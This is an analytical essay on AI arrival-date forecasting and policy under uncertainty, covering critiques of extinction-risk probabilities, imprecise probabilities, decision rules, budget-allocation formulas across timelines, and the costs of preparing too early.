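In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government prohibited the open release of AI models, for example, it would owe an explanation to the companies and users who lost by the rule, and "forecasters say 10%" wouldn't be one unless the forecasters could explain the 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify such a number to a doubter.

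A forecaster can base a probability on past cases. For example, an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

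A trusted theory can take the place of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small ones, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often very large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Forecasters have estimated how much computing AGI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor consider far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation.

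That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them put it at 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them put it close to zero. The experts' high estimates were at least a hundred times the superforecasters' low ones.

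Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. The second therefore exaggerates every risk below 1%, by a factor of 10,000 for a one-in-a-million event. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, their Brier scores would reliably show that the first is better only after about a trillion forecasts.

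That figure depends heavily on the set-up. About 80,000 questions would be enough if both answered the same ones, and roughly 800 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A determined researcher could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, but she couldn't show that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting human extinction. The lack of comparable cases is therefore the more serious problem.

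Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons why estimates might be too low. They argue that advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so have to defend them. If someone used low estimates to justify restricting people, the burden of proof would fall on that person instead.

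This rule is about when coercion is justified, and it doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be true. The essay is also about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought meant little for policy. If they had agreed with it under a more meaningful definition, they would have supported making a safe transition to AGI a global priority.

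Forecasting AGI falls somewhere between forecasting a test score and forecasting extinction. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, and that skill at short, well-defined questions may not carry over to it. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed forecasts. They also find no empirical basis for deciding whether AI experts or trained forecasters deserve more weight. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred the trained forecasters, but superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did.

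### What critics replied

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader of the essay objected, asking how they can know whether a restriction would raise or lower that risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader would add that the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

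Their claim that restrictions are "likely to increase" the risk is a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it needs the same support they demand from others. They could drop it and keep the argument from legitimacy, since a person can oppose a ban because it lacks justification without predicting its effects.

Defenders of forecasting argue that people who refuse to give numbers are still making a judgement. "Negligible" is also an estimate, but one reader may take it to mean 1% and another one in a million. Numbers also let people see when opinion is changing. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still writing that no invasion would happen, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasting can work for wars, which have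 many precedents, but much weaker evidence that it can work for AGI.

A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the outcome, and it can't learn that from a probability alone. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, such as how the expected date would move under different investment or diplomatic decisions.

### Holding a range instead of a number

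Someone who thinks any single probability would be arbitrary can use several at once. Following the economist Frank Knight (1921), many writers distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström 2021) lists "deep" uncertainty among the names for harder cases, in which decision-makers may not even know the possible outcomes or their own options. For AI arrival dates, the possible outcomes are clear enough, but the evidence doesn't single out one probability distribution over them.

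The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains how to represent a person's state of belief with a set of probability distributions. It compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion that fits the evidence. The person believes whatever the whole committee agrees on and suspends judgement on the rest. A set can show differences that a single probability can't. For example, a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin nobody has ever tossed might both get a 50% probability of heads. The committee would agree on 50% for the first coin, but its members' opinions about the second could range from 0% to 100%.

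Suppose that every probability from 2% to 40% is defensible for transformative AI arriving within ten years, by the end of 2036. Someone who holds this whole range can say that AI will probably not arrive by then, because every figure is below 50%. But she can't dismiss the possibility, because the range includes figures as high as 40%. She also can't say that AI is probably more than 24 years away. If the yearly chance implied by each figure stayed constant, the range for arrival by the end of 2050 would be 5% to 71%, so arrival by then would be likely on some defensible figures and remote on others.

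A range of probabilities for early arrival can be treated as a committee in which each member holds one figure and updates it by Bayes' rule. If AI makes progress that is five times as likely if arrival is early, a range of 2–40% shifts to 9–77%. But a committee that started with every figure from 0% to 100% would keep that range whatever it learned, because no evidence can move the members at 0% and 100%. So a person who says that absolutely nothing is known about the date holds a view that no discovery could change and that doesn't favor late arrival.

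The range should be as wide as the evidence warrants. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) warns against "incredible certitude", or strong belief without a credible foundation, and also against the nihilist who throws away credible information. It quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Simon's statement is an example of incredible certitude, while a sceptic who ignores seventy years of AI research because they think the future is unknowable is throwing away credible information.

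### Why the range doesn't settle what to do

Dominitz and Manski set out three common rules for choosing under uncertainty. A planner can maximise expected value, weighting each result by its probability. She can follow the worst-case rule, or maximin, and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Or she can minimise her largest regret, where an option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have, given what happened.

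The table applies these rules to a government choosing how much to spend on preparing for early arrival. The losses, in billions of dollars, are invented and include the cost of the programme.

| Option | Loss if AI arrives after 2036 | Loss if it arrives by then | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 200 | 4 | 80 | 140 |
| Modest programme | 20 | 100 | 22 | 52 | 40 |
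| Crash programme | 42 | 60 | 42 | 49 | 42 |

A planner who maximises expected value should do nothing if the chance of early arrival is below 17%, choose the modest programme between 17% and 35%, and choose the crash programme above that. The defensible range includes probabilities that support each option, so she can't use this rule to decide until she picks one. Under the worst-case rule, she chooses the crash programme, which limits the loss to 60. To minimise regret, she chooses the modest programme, which limits her regret to 40.

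Dominitz and Manski explain that decision theory doesn't rank any of these rules as more intelligent than the others. It does rule out dominated options, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A programme that lost 30 if AI came late and 110 if it came early would be dominated, because the modest programme does better in both cases.

The worst-case rule ignores how unlikely the worst case is, so the planner would choose the crash programme even if early arrival had a one in a million chance. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, accepts that some uncertainties, perhaps including those about AI, have no usable probabilities. But he warns that eliminating the worst case can be a serious mistake if doing so is very costly, gives up large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own. A strict limit on AI research could have all three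 effects.

Economists who study climate policy have met the same problem. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) says the worst-case rule is often too conservative and the regret rule is less so. But regret depends on which options are listed, so adding an option can change the planner's choice even if she doesn't take it. Suppose an official adds an emergency programme that loses 100 if AI comes late and only 10 if it comes early. The largest regret from the modest programme rises to 90, so the planner switches to the crash programme, whose largest regret is 50.

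Other rules use the range of probabilities directly. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several and shows with a numerical example that they can lead to different choices. Under one of them, the planner chooses the programme with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The worst case here is a probability of 40%, so she again chooses the crash programme. If the top of the range were 30%, she would choose the modest one. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains another rule, maximality, under which she may choose any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. This permits all three programmes, which reflects how little she knows but doesn't help her choose.

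An official who would rather not state a probability still has to choose whether to prepare, and her choice can imply one. If the losses in the table are right and she cares about expected value, doing nothing makes sense only if the chance of early arrival is below 17%. If she says the date is unknowable and therefore does nothing, she is acting as though she thought the chance was that low. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

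Judging each decision separately can also lead to a poor result overall. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which the first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Either bet alone could be good or bad, so she may see no reason to accept it, but refusing both gives up a certain gain of 5. Elga first argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both, but later acknowledged that one does. A funder could make the same mistake by rejecting a project that is useful only if AI comes early, and then another that is useful only if it comes late, when the two together would have been worth funding whatever the date.

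## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Someone with a wide distribution over arrival dates has to plan for several of them at once. In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord warns policymakers against two common ways of avoiding this.

### Picking a date, or waiting for one

A minister who hears that credible dates for AI's arrival run from next year to the 2050s would be ignoring the chance that it comes at another time if she planned only for the date that suits her. Ord compares her to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts also find it credible that it will stay quiet.

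In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said the mayor should prepare an evacuation plan and also start building earthworks to divert the lava, before he knows whether there will be time to finish them. If the eruption comes within a year, there is no time to build the earthworks, so the town needs the evacuation plan. If it comes in ten years, a town with only an evacuation plan will have wasted its chance to build them.

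Ord thinks the uncertainty probably won't clear up until transformative AI is almost here, when only hurried and crude responses will be possible. Officials who would rather wait until the experts agree would also use up time that slow projects need. The invented forecaster in the first table sees a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, so a five-year programme that starts now has a 28% chance of finishing too late. If she waits three years for better evidence, that chance rises to about 41%. For the wait to break even, the extra evidence would have to make the programme more than a fifth more valuable.

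### Waiting for an alarm

Even a late arrival date is a poor reason to do nothing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines astronomers detecting a spaceship that will land in thirty years. People would start thinking about it that day. Yudkowsky used the example in his 2017 essay and added that if someone proposed waiting, others would ask for a schedule of what should start when, since a person without one is just putting the problem off.

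In Russell's comparison, astronomers can see the alien ship, but sceptics dispute that we have similar evidence that transformative AI is coming. One reader of the essay pointed out that the space industry has no alarm for alien invasions because nobody has ever spotted a ship. The comparison still applies to a sceptic who accepts that transformative AI will come and argues only that it is thirty years away. She needs to explain which preparations can wait, and until when.

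Yudkowsky argued more broadly that people who wait for a clear signal will wait too long, because there will never be one that everybody accepts. He drew on an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while the room began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking whether anyone else seemed worried.

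A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to be more like the smoke, because people could always argue about what it meant. He suggested that anyone who feels too uncertain to act imagine that everyone on Earth gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and agrees what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date was not the reason for their hesitation.

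He also predicted that the heads of major AI research groups would still dismiss such worries shortly before AGI arrived. If AGI is now close, that prediction has failed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

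These warnings have done part of a fire alarm's job. The people closest to the technology no longer look calm, so an official who wants to prepare for early arrival has less reason to fear embarrassment. But although the signs grew much stronger in 2026, they did not amount to an alarm by Yudkowsky's standard, because the warnings have not produced agreement about the date or the right response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's later proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". Company leaders have a financial interest in what governments do, so outsiders have a reason to doubt their warnings that they would not have with a fire alarm.

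Another reader thought training could help, since people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they practised at school. Governments could similarly decide in advance which AI results would trigger which actions. Yudkowsky doubted that any two people drawing up such a plan would choose the same trigger. Such disagreement is a problem for a worldwide alarm, but a single government or funder can set its own triggers.

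His argument is a strong one against waiting for certainty. It doesn't follow that all work should start today, because some of it will be easier to do well once people know more about the systems involved. A planner still has to decide how much effort to put into preparing for each possible arrival date.

### A rule for dividing the budget

Suppose a funder wants to divide a fixed budget among preparing for transformative AI to arrive early, in a middle period, or late. She needs to estimate each scenario's probability and its leverage, which is how much good one unit of effort does if that scenario happens. Her leverage estimates need to assume the same level of spending on each scenario.

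The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish. A common assumption is that they are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. The expected benefit of spending an amount x on a scenario is then

probability × leverage × ln(x)

and the next dollar adds probability × leverage ÷ x. If the next dollar would do more good in one scenario than in another, the funder should move money there until the two are equal. That happens when

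share of the budget = probability × leverage ÷ (the sum of probability × leverage over all scenarios)

Suppose early, middle and late arrival have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and leverage of 3, 1.5 and 1 (invented figures). Multiplying each probability by its leverage gives 0.6, 0.45 and 0.5, for a total of 1.55, so the shares of effort are about 39%, 29% and 32%. Early arrival gets almost twice the share that its probability alone would justify. The funder is hedging, because being unprepared for early arrival would be damaging.

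The next table keeps the same probabilities and changes only the leverage.

| Leverage if arrival is early, middle, late | Early share | Middle share | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 3, 1.5, 1 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| 10, 3, 1 | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 9% | 21% | 70% |

Two people with identical timelines can therefore disagree sharply about what to fund. But ignoring a scenario is justified only if its leverage is very different from that of the others. If middle and late arrival both have leverage of 1, early arrival gets 90% of the budget only if its leverage reaches 36, and its share falls to 5% only if its leverage drops to about 0.2.

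A funder who can't settle on a single probability can still use the rule. If early arrival has leverage of 3 and everything else has leverage of 1, the rule gives early arrival 6% of the budget when its probability is 2%, and 67% when its probability is 40%. Those shares are far apart, but no probability between 2% and 40% justifies spending nothing or everything on early arrival.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why returns might be logarithmic. A field may have many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, with the hard ones worth no more on average than the easy ones. If people solve the easiest first, each doubling of total effort solves roughly the same number of new problems. The pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. Logarithmic returns are also a poor fit for projects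 that are worthless until complete, such as earthworks that don't help if they cover only half the lava's path.

The shares depend on how quickly returns diminish. According to *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a gentler curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under logarithmic returns, doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar, while on the GiveWell curve it cuts that value by a little under a quarter. In the example, the gentler curve would give 48% to early arrival, 22% to the middle period and 30% to late arrival. If returns did not diminish, the funder should put the whole budget into early arrival, which has the largest product of probability and leverage.

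### Two older models of timing

Researchers were debating when to do safety work even when most of them thought AI was decades away. In 2014, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that direct research on a distant danger suffers from "nearsightedness". Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then find that a different kind mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. She would have done better to wait until the danger was clearer.

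Other work benefits from an early start. An organisation heading in the wrong direction should correct its course as soon as possible, and people have longer to use skills they learn young. Recruiting early is especially valuable because recruits can bring in more recruits. Some research also has stages that must be done in sequence. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while an hour spent on growth might be worth ten. He therefore advised the field to spend the next decade mainly on growth and direction, and to do more specific research afterwards.

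That advice relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. The decade Ord set aside for growth has passed, and many forecasters' median dates have moved closer. Both changes weaken the case for postponing direct research, even for someone who accepts his reasoning.

A year later, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added uncertainty about the date. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in the following 50. His first model assumes logarithmic returns and can be written as

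value of early work ÷ value of late work = (probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (relevance of early work ÷ relevance of late work) × (total effort if late ÷ total effort if early)

The final ratio appears because one more researcher adds less to a problem that will eventually receive much more work. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate all three ratios. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much total effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely.

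In his second model, work done now attracts more work later, so the comparison depends on how much effort each problem has already received. His colleagues' median answer was that the late problem had received three times as much as the early one, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and tentatively concluded that the field was neglecting early arrival. But his colleagues' answers varied widely. In the first model, combining all the lowest answers gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153.

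Expected future effort also changes how the funder should divide her budget. Suppose leverage is the same in all three scenarios and she has 100 units to spend. She expects other people to add 20 units for middle arrival and 60 for late arrival before the work is needed. The total of 180 should be divided in proportion to the probabilities, with 36 for early arrival, 54 for middle and 90 for late. After subtracting what others will add, she should spend 36, 34 and 30. Late arrival gets the smallest part of her money even though it is the most likely scenario. If she has already given early arrival extra leverage because few people will work on it, she should skip this adjustment to avoid counting the same fact twice.

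### Should most people aim at early arrival?

Greenblatt agreed with Ord that people should hold a wide distribution, but he thought most of them should still focus on early arrival. He argued that few people are working on it, and that work on it can be more precise because the world will have changed less by the time AI arrives. He also thought that early arrival is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce, and that people reason better about concrete, near events. He expected work aimed at early arrival to stay useful if AI comes late more often than the reverse. He thought such work would seldom do much harm if AI came late, though another reader objected that AI companies use early dates to justify pushing the technology forward.

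Ord agrees that early work has most of these advantages. Part of the disagreement is about dates. Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within five years, while Ord gives about a 20% chance to transformative AI, a more demanding event, in the same period. If work aimed at the next five years has three times the leverage of later work, the allocation rule assigns it 75% of all effort using Greenblatt's probability and 43% using Ord's. With Ord's probability, it would get most of the effort only if its leverage were more than four times that of later work.

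In the Forethought essay, he mainly complains that people who work on AI safety undervalue slow projects. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to matter. But his own distribution gives only a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

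That loss of a fifth is only part of the case against writing the book, because the author could have done something quicker. Suppose a quick project does one unit of good if AI arrives after five years and three units if it arrives sooner. On Ord's probabilities, its expected value is 1.4, so the book has to do 1.75 units of good in the late scenario to match it. On Greenblatt's probabilities, the book has to do four. Ord accepts that direct work is more valuable now because it is neglected. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains her best option about half the time once she allows for AI timelines.

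Ord thinks many slow projects easily meet such a threshold. He told Wiblin that even a project that loses half its value to the risk of early arrival is worth doing if it would otherwise have ten or a hundred times the impact of the alternative. More than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities. Allan Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance when Ord first met him ten years ago, and it now employs hundreds of people. But Ord chose these examples because they succeeded. Many new organisations fail and most books change very little, so a realistic estimate of how much more impact slow projects have must include the ones that failed.

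The newsletter Multiplier works through a slow project with a much smaller multiple, a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and then makes its holder 40% more effective each year until 2036. It starts from Greenblatt's rough view of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. That is later than his dates for the technology because many of those decisions will follow the automation of AI research.

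| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting by leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

If leverage is ignored, the degree is only just worthwhile. The student gives up her influence over 15% of the decisions and gains 40% more influence over the 45% that fall between 2029 and 2036, a gain of 18%. With leverage included, she gives up 44% to gain about 17%. The result depends heavily on the leverage figures, since the degree stops being worthwhile once the years before 2029 have more than 1.2 times the leverage of the years from 2029 to 2036. Multiplier adapted its figures from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey inside the funder Coefficient Giving, and says they may be completely wrong.

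Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that leverage also differs between kinds of work. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is better, and the note estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. One reason is that slower change would give institutions more time to stop a small group from seizing power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

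Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage that. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, while a later arrival leaves time to train people and build organisations. Efforts to make the future better if humanity avoids a takeover probably have the most leverage if arrival is more than ten years away, partly because humanity is then more likely to avoid one. Greenblatt considered this the best argument against his view, though he was not persuaded.

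Forethought presents these figures as rough. The future looks less valuable with arrival in 2045 mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's may have more influence by then. That is a political forecast almost twenty years ahead, so anyone who distrusts long-range forecasts should give it little weight. The difference between researchers and funders is more reliable because it depends mostly on how fast each can put resources to use.

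### Sharing the work

Ord recommends that governments and the safety community make sure someone is working on each plausible period, while individuals specialise. The allocation rule supports this, because when the field has divided its effort optimally, one more unit of effort does the same expected good in every scenario. A newcomer can then choose the work that suits her. Someone who can achieve a lot now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to reach a senior government post over the next decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

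People who plan for late arrival also have to plan for a different world. In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. He advises these planners to rely less on whoever holds power today, to consider policies that look impossible now, and to avoid statements that would discredit them if AI took longer. That last recommendation is hard to combine with hedging against early arrival, which requires someone to warn the public soon. A warning that gives a probability instead of a year would serve both purposes, as long as the press reports the probability.

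The evidence on how the field now divides its effort is mostly impressions. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. He thinks AI safety professionals already hedge strongly against it and may have started to bet on it, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing. Multiplier suspects the field may already be close to the weighted shares in the table above, which give 44% to the years before 2029. One of Ord's readers thought the hedge was too weak, because much research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be plenty of time to use the results. None of them counted projects or money, so the claim that the field has overcommitted to early arrival remains unproved.

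Fear of regret can distort how people divide their effort in either direction. Cotton-Barratt observed in 2015 that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on a danger that will probably look imaginary afterwards, which discourages work on early arrival. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord noticed that people considering slow projects have the opposite fear, that they will feel like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete. Either choice may have been right given what the person knew at the time, even if the work turns out to be unnecessary.

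## The costs of preparing too early

A government that acts on an early date for AI that turns out to be wrong harms many people, whereas someone who gives years to a project that AI makes obsolete bears most of the loss herself. The government may have funded the wrong research, written rules for systems that nobody uses any more, or taken powers that it won't give up. Sceptics are right to raise this problem, which exists for anyone who accepts that AI might arrive late.

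### How likely early arrival has to be

Suppose an official can start a programme now or leave it until later. Her choice depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that AI arrives before a later programme could be ready
- L, the loss that acting now would prevent if that happened
- c, the cost of acting now
- d, any further harm from having acted early if AI comes late

She should act now if

pL > c + (1 − p)d

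which is the same as saying that p has to be greater than (c + d) ÷ (L + d). If the programme would prevent a loss of 50, costs 1 and does no further harm, it is worth starting at any chance above 2%. If it also does harm of 5 when AI comes late, the chance has to be above about 11%. The table extends the calculation (all figures are invented).

| Harm if AI comes late (d) | Threshold if L = 50 and c = 1 | Threshold if L = 50 and c = 5 |
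|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 11% | 18% |
| 20 | 30% | 36% |
| 50 | 51% | 55% |

Two officials who agree about the date can therefore disagree about a policy because they expect it to do different amounts of harm. If early arrival means arrival by the end of 2036, near-ignorance supports a probability of about 5%. That is enough to justify the cheap, harmless programme, but it would not be enough if the same programme had a harm of 5.

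The test is easy to misuse. L should include only the loss that the programme would prevent, so a disaster that would cost trillions does not justify a programme that would do nothing about it. If the official will eventually need the programme anyway, c is only the extra cost of starting early, such as paying her staff to redo work.

### Money, research and careers

Preparing can be expensive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value people place on their own lives, which implies that each would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the risk from AI falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases he models, at least 1% is justified even without counting any benefit to future generations.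 In the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion a year.

Danial Lashkari (2023), who discussed an earlier version of Jones's paper, praised its boldness but stressed the "huge uncertainty" about the numbers that go into it. Money that a government rushes into AI projects may also come out of pandemic defences, which are useful whenever AI arrives. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI disasters.

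Research can lose its value when methods change. Ord points out in the Forethought essay that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote it, and he expects the core technology to change as much again by 2035. The AI Futures Project gives an example of a debate that new technology made outdated. In the 2010s, people who worried about AI in public life concentrated on programs that predicted which defendants would reoffend or which patients would develop sepsis. Most were simple statistical formulas, and a hospital that wanted one had to buy it, install it and train its doctors. Doctors later started using language models without waiting for their hospitals. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions.

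Some lessons of the older research still apply, but guidance on how hospitals should buy a sepsis predictor helps little when a doctor types a treatment plan into a chatbot. Anyone who had spent heavily in 2015 to prepare for AI to arrive by 2020 would have faced the same problem on a larger scale.

The harm to careers is harder to measure, because people seldom record the projects they abandon. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might come too soon for the book to matter. He wrote it anyway, and many people who work on those threats have told him that it inspired them to do so. If he had dropped the book, nobody would have known that it could have had this effect.

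### Rules that came before the standards

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* reported that the Commission wanted to postpone them by more than a year. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the delay was meant to give officials time to produce the standards, tools and guidelines that companies needed to comply.

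Lawmakers adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the original deadline. The requirements now start in December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for those built into other products. Until negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, companies had to prepare for the August deadline without knowing whether it would be postponed.

This is a real but moderate drawback of setting obligations before anyone has worked out how to meet them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendments kept the Act's overall structure and added some new prohibitions. The revision took about seven months. The Act is an imperfect test of the sceptic's argument, because the delayed requirements concern everyday uses of AI and were not based on an expectation that AGI would arrive early.

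Rules can also fit new events badly. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important gaps in that requirement. It uses a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to argue that similar incidents may go unreported unless regulators interpret the rules according to their purpose. It also warns that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. The main state laws on frontier AI are newer than the Act, so waiting a year or two to write a rule doesn't guarantee a better one.

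Some policies do harm that lawmakers can't undo by amending them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the restrictions may leave China short of chips at the critical time. Ord writes in the Forethought essay that if it arrives in 2035, they may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. Repealing the restrictions then would not eliminate that industry. Ord adds that the White House considered the danger of backfiring when it drafted the controls but was concentrating on shorter timelines.

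### After a false alarm

Public warnings also lose credibility if the predicted date passes without the predicted events. Ord expects some people to treat the whole case for concern about AI as discredited if the events of *AI 2027* don't happen on time. He thinks most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He fears that people who work on AI risk could have lost much of their influence by 2035.

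The higher the probability a forecaster gives to an event that doesn't happen, the more trust she should lose. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gives expert-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive, the reader can use Bayes' rule to update his trust in each of them. The second forecaster's share of that trust falls from 50% to 49% if she said 10%, to 34% if she said 50%, and to less than 10% if she said 90%. If newspapers wrongly reported that she was certain, readers who believed them would stop trusting her altogether.

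Real audiences may react differently, and most of the evidence comes from weather warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe storms. The true rate of false alarms in a county helped predict whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, compared regions and found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. Trainor and colleagues put the increase at 29–40%.

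Other surveys found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Around 30% of them lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. A county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take it.

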